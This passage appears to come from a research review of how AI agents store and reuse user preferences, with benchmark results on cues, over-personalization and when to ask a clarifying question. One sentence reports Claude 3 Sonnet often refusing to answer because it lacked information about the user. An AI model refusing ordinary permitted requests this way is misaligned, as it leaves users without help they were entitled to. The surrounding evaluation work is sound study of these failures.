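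Research on factual conflicts has examined this competition more closely by giving a model a statement that contradicts what it learned in training and recording which one it follows. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their trained answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed the new text about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the text. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, which left the rest inconsistent with the new name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new claim.

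Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. When a false statement preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before reading the statement, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models were also more likely to resist the false statement when the fact was well known.

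These results are consistent with MemPABench, where the agent made near-perfect choices when it had the preference in plain words. They also suggest why a preference buried in an old email has less effect. The comparison is limited, though, because a false claim about a film's director contradicts something the model learned, whereas nothing in its training contradicts the fact that a particular user has hay fever. The claim about the director also answers the question directly, while the model has to infer that a note about hay fever matters when planning a picnic.

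The wording of the task made the largest difference. The models followed the false statement almost every time when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. A request to plan a picnic contains neither instruction, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give a stored preference.

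## How do explicit cues in the request change what the agent does?

An agent asked to plan a picnic has to work out whether anything it knows about the user matters, unless the user adds a cue such as "and remember my hay fever". A cue is wording that points to a relevant stored preference or describes what has changed. Cues complicate test results because an agent may do well only when the request contains one.

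### Four kinds of cue

Each kind of cue takes over a different part of the agent's work.

| Cue | Example | What the agent no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Lay the table the way I like it" | Notice that a preference applies | Find the preference, adapt it and follow it |
| Name of a stored routine | "Lay out my breakfast setup" | Notice, and guess which record to look for | Recall what the routine contains, adapt it and follow it |
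| Statement of what has changed | "Use the coffee table this time" | Work out which part of the routine is different | Recall the rest and fit it to the new place |
| Restatement of the preference | "Put the cup next to the plate" | Notice, find and interpret the preference | Carry it out |

A name helps retrieval because most systems search by the wording of the request, and a repeated name is easy to match. Stating what has changed helps the agent distinguish the general parts of a routine from the incidental ones. If the user mentions only a new table, the agent can reasonably assume that everything else stays the same.

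Restating a preference in the request works very well. In MemPABench, for example, agents chose the right setting 99% of the time when given the preference in plain words. But a user who has to repeat a preference gains nothing from the agent having stored it.

### What "this time" adds

MEMENTO's small test of moving a routine to another piece of furniture used the wording "on [another receptacle] this time". A full request might be "Set up my breakfast on the coffee table this time", which names the routine and the new location. "This time" also implies that there were other times, so the agent has reason to look for a record of the routine and assume the rest of it still applies. The phrase suggests that the change is an exception and that the agent shouldn't rewrite the stored routine, though the test didn't score this.

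In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, Kwon and colleagues attribute Qwen 2.5 72B's higher percent complete in the new locations to this wording, which they suggest reduced ambiguity and steered the model toward its memory. This is plausible, but the new requests differed from the original ones in three ways: the location was new, the request stated it, and "this time" pointed to the past. They report no run with a new location and no cue, and none with the original location and a cue, so their results don't show how much the cue contributed.

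The agent's individual placements could hint at whether the cue led Qwen to consult its memory. If it did, Qwen should have chosen the right objects more often, not just put more of the same objects in the right place.

GPT-4o did worse in the new locations even though the wording was the same. If the cue also helped GPT-4o, the change of location made its task harder than it appears from the scores.

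### When the request leaves out the routine's name

A second small test in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* measures the effect of a cue more directly. The researchers took ten tasks from each of three simulated homes and reworded the requests to refer to the stored knowledge indirectly. For example, "Can you set my afternoon tea time routine?" became a request in which the user mentions being about to have afternoon tea and asks the robot to "set things up as I like them". A "graduation gifted book" became a book the user received for completing their studies.

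| Model | Request | Success rate | Percent complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | Indirect | 73.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Indirect | 53.3% | 59.6% |

Out of 30 tasks, GPT-4o's successes fell from 27 to 22 and Qwen's from 20 to 16. With so few tasks, even if GPT-4o had five new failures and no new successes, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. But both models got worse by a similar amount, in the expected direction.

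The indirect requests still contain a cue. They replace the name of a routine with a general reminder, such as "as I like them" or, in a request to set up the dining table, "as I prefer". The agents should therefore have known that a preference applied, but some apparently couldn't work out which one, or what it contained. A request with no reminder, such as "I'm about to have tea, could you set the table?", would probably have produced a larger drop.

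The cause could lie in the search as well as in the model. Rewording a request changes which records look similar to it, and "routine" is a useful search term. If Kwon and colleagues made sure the models were given the right record here, as in their main test, the models failed to connect it with the request.

### A one-sentence reminder

PrefEval tests the general reminder on a much larger scale, in conversations with chat assistants. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, paired 1,000 preferences with questions on 20 everyday topics. For example, a user who has said they don't like jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote the questions so that an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. A model following the commonsense default should therefore fail.

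Each preference came in three forms. The user stated it in one sentence, revealed it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentioned it in passing during a conversation about something else. Between the preference and the question, the researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgments found that 5% were wrong.

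Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of answering:

- **No help:** The model simply answers the question.
- **Reminder:** A sentence after the question asks the model to consider the earlier discussion and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference".
- **Self-criticism:** The model answers, checks its answer against the user's preferences and rewrites it.
- **Worked examples:** The model first reads five examples of an assistant reasoning about a user's preferences.
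- **Retrieval:** A search finds the earlier exchanges most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt.

The project's leaderboard, Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, gives results with and without the reminder for preferences that users had stated directly on one topic, restaurants for travelers. The short conversations had 10 unrelated exchanges (about 3,000 tokens) and the long ones had 300 (about 103,000 tokens).

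| Model | Short, no reminder | Short, reminder | Long, no reminder | Long, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5% | 96% | 4% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

The reminder doesn't include the preference or its location. In the short conversations, GPT-4o applied the preference almost every time with the reminder but seldom without it. It could evidently find the preference, and its main difficulty was recognizing that the preference was relevant. In the long conversations, the reminder helped GPT-4o much less and didn't help Gemini 1.5 Pro at all, presumably because these models could no longer find the preference among so much other text. For o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, recognizing relevance remained the main problem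 even in the long conversations.

Across all 20 topics, the reminder did better than self-criticism and worked examples, both of which require much more text. Retrieval did best for most models, though the reminder matched or beat it for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, some models scored lower with self-criticism than with no help, because a model that couldn't find the preference tended to invent one and switch to another option.

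The reminder also had a large effect on multiple-choice scores when users only implied their preferences. *PREF* (2025), which proposes a method for evaluating personalized text, cites PrefEval results for three older models. They scored 27% to 37% without the reminder and 84% to 91% with it, where random guessing would give 25%.

The reminder had side effects when models wrote their own answers. It implies that a relevant preference exists, which can lead a model that can't find one to invent it. Zhao and colleagues found that prompting methods reduced the number of answers that ignored the preference but led models to invent more preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Some answers also stated the right preference and then recommended something that violated it, and a reminder can't fix the problem of not acting on a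 preference already identified.

Cues outside the request can also affect what the agent does. Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference in a conversation more often when the researchers added others, even when these were on unrelated topics. Adding conflicting preferences also made it follow the first one more often. The researchers suspect that a conversation full of preferences makes the model pay more attention to all of them.

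### Do newer models still need reminding?

The leaderboard stops at models from 2024. A more recent run of PrefEval also used an old model, but it shows what a system can do without a cue from the user. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the full conversation, in which ten unrelated exchanges followed the preference. The model followed the preference 3.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% when it had no memory of the conversation. With their own memory system, which adds a short profile of the user to every request, it followed the preference 60.5% of the time. The profile is somewhat like a reminder in every request, but it also states the preference.

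Newer models use preferences much more often on other benchmarks. In the Act tests by Feng and colleagues, where the requests contained no hints, Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on directly stated preferences about twice as often as GPT-4o.

The change is larger when the preference is easy to find. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a list of 16 short statements about a user. Each model then answered the same request in two situations, only one of which called for a certain preference. The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of scored pairs, so they seldom ignored it. The default prompt told the models to use memories when relevant, which is a mild cue, but removing that clause hardly changed how often they wrongly chose the preference-based reply in a multiple-choice version of the test. A short list is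 far easier to use than a remark buried in months of conversation, so these results don't show that newer models have solved the problem PrefEval tests.

A cue can still change what newer models do, even when they don't need to search for information about the user. In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) supplied one stored fact about the user with each request and varied only whether the user invited the assistant to draw on earlier conversations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B on 200 pairs of requests each. The invitation raised average scores by 27.0 to 41.3 points on a 100-point scale of how much the answer used the fact. Measured helpfulness stayed about the same.

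The models had the fact in both cases, so the invitation can't have helped them find it. But the facts were sensitive ones, such as a private event the user had once disclosed, so a model may have detected the fact and omitted it for that reason. That reason doesn't apply to how someone likes their breakfast laid, so a cue could have quite a different effect there.

### A test that would separate the effects

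To find out whether a household agent struggles with a new location or just fails to notice that an old routine applies, researchers could vary the location and the cue separately. This takes four requests:

| Location | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | "Set out breakfast on the kitchen table." | "Set out breakfast on the kitchen table the way I like it." |
| Changed | "Set out breakfast on the coffee table." | "Set out breakfast on the coffee table the way I like it." |

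All four requests name the table. If only the requests for a new location named it, they would give the agent information that the others didn't, as happened in MEMENTO. The cue is a general reminder because "this time" would sound odd when nothing has changed.

Suppose that two agents get the following success rates, which are invented:

| Agent | Same location, no cue | Same location, cue | New location, no cue | New location, cue |
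|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Without a cue in the request, changing the location lowers both agents' scores by 30 points. With a cue, it lowers Agent A's score by only 5 points but still lowers Agent B's by 30. Agent A can apply a routine at a new table but often doesn't unless the request includes a cue. A cue raises Agent B's score slightly whether or not the location changes, so that agent's main difficulty is probably adapting the routine.

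The difference between the two agents shows up as an interaction, which is the cue's benefit in the new location minus its benefit in the old one:

- Agent A: (85 − 50) − (90 − 80) = 25 points
- Agent B: (60 − 50) − (90 − 80) = 0 points

MEMENTO's comparison is closest to one between the first and last columns of results. From those columns alone, Agent A would seem to improve by 5 points when the location changed, and Agent B would seem to lose 20. Neither figure shows the 30 points that both agents lose when the user gives no cue. Qwen's higher percent complete in new locations could hide such a loss.

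The test would also need runs without memory. If an agent that knew nothing about the user succeeded at 45% of the tasks in the new location, Agent A's 50% without a cue would mean it was hardly using its memory there. The cue should make no difference in the runs without memory. If it did, its wording would reveal part of the answer.

Such a test would have to be much larger than MEMENTO's. With 12 separate tasks for each kind of request, the standard error of Agent A's 25-point interaction would be about 23 points, so chance alone could easily produce one that large. With 100 tasks each, it would be about 8 points. Using the same routines for all four kinds of request would usually make the estimate more precise. Researchers could then replace the reminder with the name of the routine, or with a full restatement, to see which step is hard for the agent.

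### What it costs to rely on cues

A test with cues measures how well an agent serves users who remember to give them. In the short restaurant conversations, GPT-4o followed the preference 98% of the time with a reminder and 7% without. If a user remembered to add one to a share *c* of their requests, the agent would follow the preference in

0.98c + 0.07(1 − c)

of them. A user who remembered half the time would get suitable advice about 53% of the time. To reach 90%, they would have to remember in about 91% of their requests.

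Users are likely to leave out the cue when they most need the agent's memory. Someone planning a picnic may not be thinking about pollen, and if they were, they could mention it themselves. A user who told the agent about their hay fever months ago may also assume it will take this into account. If it doesn't, the plan will look normal, so the user may not notice the mistake until they have symptoms.

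The user also has to remember to call their afternoon tea a "routine", since the results with indirect requests suggest that other wording sometimes fails. A partner or guest who had never heard that name would have even more trouble.

Developers can take over some of this work, most simply by automatically adding a reminder like RealPref's to every request. But the reminder would also appear in requests to which no preference applies, and the agent might then invent one, as models did in PrefEval.

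Training can make the reminder unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on answers it had written with the reminder, using 80% of PrefEval's topics. On the remaining topics, the trained model followed preferences without a reminder more often than the original model did with retrieval. It also followed preferences in conversations much longer than the ones it was trained on.

An agent could also ask the user whether a routine applies, for example, "Shall I lay it the way you have it in the kitchen?" The user could answer in one word and wouldn't have to remember what the agent has stored. MEMENTO doesn't let agents ask such questions, so an agent that is unsure has to guess.

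## When should a preference not be carried over?

Benchmarks such as PrefEval and MEMENTO penalize an agent for ignoring a stored preference, so an agent that always applied the closest preference it could find would score well. In ordinary use, that agent would often over-apply preferences, following them in situations where the user doesn't hold them or where they are out of place.

Suppose a user likes their robot to vacuum as soon as they leave for work. The robot should wait if the user's partner has just come home from a night shift and is asleep in the next room. The user's recorded preferences may not include this exception, because the partner worked days when the user set up the routine. Similarly, an office worker who sends colleagues blunt two-line messages ending with a joke may want an assistant to draft messages the same way, but probably not a reply to a customer who has complained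 about a late refund.

A preference may also apply in only one place. Someone who keeps the bedroom blinds shut because of a street lamp may want them open in a holiday flat. Preferences can lapse too, as when a user who wanted high-protein dinners while training for a race stops running and no longer needs them. And two preferences can conflict, for example when a user likes quiet evenings but wants a noisy dishwasher to finish before bedtime.

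Applying a preference where it doesn't belong can leave the user worse off than having no memory. An agent that misses a preference usually falls back on the commonsense default, which suits most people fairly well. But an agent that has learned a user likes humor might send a joke to an angry customer, which hardly anyone would want. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents with file memory often applied work preferences in personal life, or the reverse.

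### Jokes for the tax office

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leave out preferences that don't belong in a formal message. They gave each of ten invented users a memory of about 152 entries, five of which were preferences about writing: a role to play, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. The models wrote 39 messages for each user, including a letter to a tax official about a discrepancy.

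Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited which messages and kept only the cases where all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a message and 3.3 did not. DeepSeek-R1 then checked whether each message reflected each preference, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 89% of a sample.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
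|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 235B hardly distinguished between the two kinds of preference. One model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Models failed especially often to leave out nicknames and emojis. These lapses can make a message less effective as well as wrong in tone. Gemini 3 Pro's messages scored 4.9 on a five-point scale of effectiveness without the preferences in memory and 3.7 with them, though GPT-5.2 scored about the same either way.

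The prompt probably encouraged some of this. It followed an OpenAI template, under which stored knowledge about the user "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". When the researchers added a two-sentence instruction to include only appropriate preferences and suppress the rest, Gemini's misapplication rate fell from 86% to 13% and Claude's from 53% to 14%. GPT-5.2 improved less, from 41% to 22%, and DeepSeek from 61% to 41%. None of the four lost more than four percentage points on suitable preferences. Yoon and colleagues stress that the instruction doesn't solve the problem completely.

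### Vegetables with added protein

It is fairly obvious that a tax official doesn't want jokes. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a benchmark called RPEval from everyday requests, where the limits of a preference are less clear. Each item pairs a request with a preference and one of three labels:

- **Ignore:** The preference should play no part in the reply.
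- **Support:** The reply can draw on the preference, but general suggestions are welcome too.
- **Dominate:** The reply has to follow the preference.

In one "ignore" case, a parent who likes high-protein food asks for fresh dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggests chicken rolls, a beef salad and a shrimp stir-fry. In another, a user who enjoys challenging routes asks for a family-friendly drive, and the model recommends gravel roads and a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall.

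GPT-4.1 generated the items, and people checked about 1,000 of them to produce a test set of 953. In one test, the models had to choose the right label for a preference. In the other, they wrote a reply, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the reply used the preference as the label required. The results below are for models prompted to consider whether the preference applied.

| | Chose "ignore" when correct | Ignored the preference in the reply when correct | Followed an essential preference in the reply |
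|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 38% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 4% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 8% | 100% |

DeepSeek-V3 recognized more than a third of the irrelevant preferences when it had to label them, but kept almost none of them out of its replies. When GPT-5 had to label several preferences at once, it labeled all of them correctly for 2% of requests, compared with 73% for people.

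The reported gap between people and models is probably somewhat overstated. When human annotators disagreed with GPT-4.1's label, the researchers showed them the model's reasons and kept the item only if the annotators changed their minds. This removed some of the cases that people find hard. But the researchers dropped fewer than 4% of the items checked, so this can't account for much of the gap.

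The reminder was also much less effective than the instruction in *BenchPreS*. GPT-5 ignored irrelevant preferences in 7% of replies without the reminder and 8% with it. The wording may matter, since the models here were only told that some preferences "can be ignored", while Yoon and colleagues told the models to suppress them. The conventions of a letter to a court may also be easier for a model to infer than what a parent wants for a child's dinner.

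### Do better followers over-apply more?

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply more suitable preferences consistently apply more unsuitable ones as well. Their figures support this only weakly. The correlation between the two rates is 0.49 across the ten models but 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences of either kind. The four models they class as largest all applied 87% to 89% of suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%.

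Comparing the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning is more informative. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE raised both rates, apparently because it made the models more thorough about carrying out whatever they found in memory. But when instructed to suppress unsuitable preferences, Qwen3 235B did better on both measures with reasoning than without it.

On RPEval, Feng, Gan and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. This is true of the written replies, where Qwen2.5-7B did best, but the same model did worst in the labeling test. Its written replies also neglected a third of the essential preferences. A weak model can do well at ignoring irrelevant preferences because it seldom acts on any preference.

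Capable models can follow preferences well without over-applying them, although many that follow them well also over-apply them. Newer models still do this. In PairPref, models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra usually used a preference even in the situation that didn't call for it.

Over-personalization also depends on the memory system. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which measures it, more elaborate systems generally did worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 (higher is better) with no memory, 56.0 with a simple search of past conversations and 46.3 with Mem0. The difference between the two memory systems is more informative than the drop from 83.1, because a model with no memory has little to over-apply.

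### When the records disagree

Sometimes an agent can't tell which preference applies, however carefully it reads the user's records. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases. In one, a seasonal firefighter called Greg asks how to handle drinking around work and training. His records show he usually abstains on weeknights and drinks moderately at weekends. But he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and declined on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he has duty the next day, which he doesn't mention in his request.

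The benchmark has 193 cases like Greg's, in which the answer depends on a missing detail. In another 121, the user keeps adopting and dropping a habit, and in 227, sources such as a clinic and a parent contradict each other. Yang and colleagues gave five models all the relevant records and six distracting ones, and had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 score the replies. A reply could earn up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the records.

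Even the best model averaged less than 15 points out of 20, although it had all the information it needed to detect the conflict. All five models (GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored lowest on asking the user. They often described the conflict and then recommended one course of action anyway. When a user's habits kept changing, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but less than 0.7 for asking and about 1 or less for confidence.

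One of these users, Riley, wants to improve at the piano and keeps restarting the same 30-minute practice routine after it lapses. GPT-4o's plan used Riley's preferences for pop arrangements and printed fingering guides. But GPT-4o did not ask why the earlier attempts had failed, though the answer would determine whether another practice plan would help.

Two features of the test probably lowered the scores for asking. The prompt told the models to respond "as if you know the user well", which doesn't encourage questions. A reply also gets no points for asking if it covers both possibilities instead. For example, telling Greg to abstain if he has duty tomorrow and drink moderately if he doesn't could serve him as well as a question would. But such a reply would score high on confidence, so the low confidence scores show that models often committed themselves without enough evidence.

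Simple policies don't solve the problem. Following the majority of records produced a tie in 28% of the cases that depended on a missing detail, and following the latest record assumes that the user's current phase will last. Yang and colleagues had models choose among six actions before replying: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or suggest an easily reversible trial. This improved the replies of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still committed to an answer in 37% of the cases with changing habits.

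An agent also needs both sides of a conflict in its memory. If it sees only Greg's weekend drinking, it has no reason to ask about his duty roster. When the researchers had memory systems extract the records from conversations, the share of cases that retained both sides ranged from 92% with Letta to 46% with MemOS.

### Apply the preference, ask, or use the default?

A simple rule can show when a question is worth the trouble. Take the user who likes the robot to vacuum when they leave for work, and suppose that the robot doesn't know whether the partner is asleep. By default, it would wait until the evening. Let *p* be the chance that the preference holds this morning, *G* the gain over the default if it does, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *c* the cost of sending the user a question. The three choices are worth:

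- Apply the preference: pG − (1 − p)L
- Ask: pG − c
- Use the default: 0

If the robot asks, it vacuums after a yes and waits after a no. This avoids the loss L, but asking always subtracts c. With the invented values p = 0.6, G = 3, L = 9 and c = 0.5, the expected value is −1.8 for applying the preference, 1.3 for asking and 0 for the default, so the robot should ask even though the preference probably holds.

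With the same gain, loss and cost, the best choice changes with *p* as follows:

| Chance that the preference holds | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Use the default |
| About 17% to 94% | Ask |
| Above about 94% | Apply the preference |

If the robot can't reach the user, it should vacuum only when *p* is above L/(G + L), or 75%. When a mistake would do less harm, asking is best over a narrower range of *p*. With a loss of 1 instead of 9, the robot should vacuum without asking whenever *p* is above 50%. With the original gain and loss, asking would never be the best choice if the penalty for a question were above 2.25.

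The same reasoning explains why some preferences should apply almost everywhere. If a user has a peanut allergy, leaving peanuts out of a meal needlessly does little harm, but including them could be very harmful. If the gain from leaving them out when it matters is 100 and the loss when it doesn't is 1, applying the preference is better than following the default whenever *p* is above about 1%.

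*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a similar calculation, in which the value of each action is a linear function of *p* and the agent should choose the action with the highest value. In this model, a question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does next. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four areas, including flight booking and medical diagnosis.

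### Where would the agent get *p*?

The rule's biggest omission is how the agent would estimate *p*, and a wrong estimate can lead to a bad decision. A robot that estimated *p* at 0.95 would vacuum, expecting a gain of 2.4. If the true figure were 0.6, it would lose 1.8 on average.

The agent could ask the language model how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than a human tester on 200 multiple-choice questions, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with appropriate confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and its tests cover factual accuracy, not subjective advice. Neither study shows how well a model can judge whether a particular user would want something today. The RPEval results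 suggest that *p* would often be too high, since models treated most irrelevant preferences as relevant.

Feng, Gan and colleagues propose a method, RP-Reasoner, that uses the wording of the request as evidence. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here *i* is how the user wants the preference used, *q* is the request and *m* is the memory. The first factor on the right is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if they wanted the preference used that way. For example, a parent who wanted high-protein dishes for the child would probably have said so. The second factor is how likely such a user is to want the preference used that way at all. The model ranks "ignore", "support" and "dominate" on each factor and picks the option with the lowest total rank.

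With this method, the four models ignored 70% to 78% of irrelevant preferences in their replies, compared with 2% to 38% with the reminder. They followed essential preferences about as often as before. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the method handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. When RPEval requests involved several preferences, however, it handled all of them correctly only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. The method also produces a ranking, so an agent would still need a way to convert the ranking into a probability.

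Past behavior could provide an estimate. If the user had let the robot vacuum on nine of the last ten mornings when the partner was home, 0.9 would be a reasonable first estimate. This method requires records of where a preference applied, and it fails when the situation is new, as it was on the first morning after a night shift.

The gain and loss are also hard to estimate. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a solver measures the value of each question by calculating how much the missing fact matters to a plan, but no solver can calculate how much a tired partner minds the noise. The rule assumes that the user answers correctly, but the user might not know either, and the agent doesn't ask the partner, who bears most of the loss.

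The rule also leaves out compromises. The robot could vacuum only the far end of the house, and an assistant could offer a few suggestions based on a preference and a few general ones.

Finally, the rule counts only the benefit of a question to the task at hand. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an assistant that has to guess many preferences, where each question carries the same penalty as one wrong guess. Under the vacuuming rule, asking with that penalty would never be better than following the default. For the assistant, asking can still be worthwhile because one answer may help with several other guesses. It can also be worthwhile for a robot that will face the same choice again. If the user replies "not when he's been on nights", the robot can stop asking about the other mornings, provided it stores the condition along with the routine.

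## Which forms of memory make a preference easier to reuse?

A robot that learns not to vacuum after a night shift needs somewhere to store that condition. If its memory is a log of past vacuuming, the condition has no obvious place there. The form of memory also affects how easily an agent can change one part of a routine and keep the rest. The breakfast routine, for example, could take at least five forms:

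| Form | What it holds about breakfast | What is easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| Full task record | The request and every step the robot took | Very little, since the kitchen table appears in many steps |
| Summary | The request and a short account of the steps | The table, which appears once or twice |
| Bare instruction | "Put the cup and plate side by side on the kitchen table. That's my breakfast setup." | Any detail, but the agent has to work out the steps |
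| General rule | "Drinks go next to the plate" | The objects and the place, which the rule leaves open |
| Structured profile | Separate entries for the cup, the plate, the table and how they relate | Any one entry, if the others stay consistent with it |

### Turning examples into a rule

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to condense a few examples of tidying into a rule. In one case, the user keeps yellow shirts and white socks in a drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in a closet. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarized this as light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet. It then used the rule to put away clothes that weren't in the examples, such as navy socks.

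The test used 96 written scenarios, with two examples for each drawer, shelf or other storage place. The table shows how often the model put new objects where the user wanted them.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commonsense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

When the model had the clothing examples but no rule, it put black and navy socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, just as it did with no examples. It sorted sensibly by type of clothing but missed that this user sorts by color. Writing a summary first makes the model decide what the examples have in common. GPT-5.5's household plans also improved when it first stated the preference it had inferred.

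But a rule can lose details. When the model worked from its own summary, it misplaced about 8% of the objects in the user's examples. It could have looked up where these went if it had kept the examples. Some older models tended to list the objects instead of stating a general rule. One of them placed 84.1% of the familiar objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones.

The scenarios also suit rules unusually well. A summary written by a person led to 97.5% accuracy, so a short rule could describe nearly all the placements. Real shelves are less orderly, and in the later study by Ramachandruni and Chernova, which used people's own arrangements, the best system chose the right surface for 59% of objects.

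Wu and colleagues also built a robot that put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the overhead camera located, so the failures came from finding, recognizing and handling objects. The rules made recognition easier. The image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among a rule's broad categories, such as clothing or fruit, but only 70.7% when choosing among the names of individual objects in the room.

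TidyBot's rules link kinds of object to places and ways of putting them down, so they can't express a preference for keeping a cup next to a plate. *Inferring the Unspoken* later extended the idea to the order of actions and to new scenes, and MEMENTO added routines that involve several objects.

### What the recorded actions add

In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, Kwon and colleagues compared three forms of memory on 30 tasks from the MEMENTO benchmark: MEMENTO's usual full episodic records, summaries that kept the user's original instruction and described the main steps in two or three sentences, and the instruction alone.

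| Model | Full records | Summaries | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.7% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% |

The poor results with bare instructions are surprising, because the instruction contains the whole preference. GPT-4o completed ten fewer tasks with instructions than with summaries. The summary also describes the steps, which may have helped GPT-4o connect the instruction with particular objects and furniture in the home, but the researchers didn't test this.

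For the two large models, summaries worked about as well as full records. The small models did worse with summaries. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the loss of in-context learning, where a model learns how to do a task from examples in its prompt. A full record shows the agent searching a room, going to a cup, picking it up and placing it, with each command in the correct format. The command for placing an object has five parts, including the surface and any object it should go next to. With only a summary, a small model may choose the right place for the cup but write the command incorrectly or leave out the step of going to the cupboard first.

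All four models received records of GPT-4o's runs, so the small models weren't copying their own mistakes. The evidence is still thin, because with summaries Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on only six fewer tasks out of 30, and Qwen 2.5 7B on two fewer. Even if summaries didn't turn any of Llama's failures into successes, an exact paired test would give p = 0.03.

GPT-4o seems to need the recorded actions much less. In a separate test on tasks with one preference, it succeeded 80.6% of the time with intact records, equally often with the steps shuffled, and 82.6% of the time with every placing step deleted.

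A small model may therefore learn both what the user wants and how to operate the robot from a full record. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the model the bare instruction for the right routine, along with a full record of an unrelated task. If its success rate recovered, the model would need an example of how to act but not a record of this particular routine. The agent could then keep a few good demonstrations for general use and store each user's preferences in a shorter form that is easier to change. In the warehouse study, detailed records of a route became much less useful when the robot started somewhere else.

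### A routine as a graph

Kwon and colleagues built a user profile that breaks each preference into parts. It is a graph, a set of items (nodes) joined by labeled links (edges), with five types of node:

- **User:** the person the preferences belong to
- **Knowledge:** a named preference, such as "breakfast setup", with a description
- **Pattern:** one step of a routine, such as placing the cup on the kitchen table
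- **Object:** a thing, such as the cup
- **Location:** a place, such as the kitchen table

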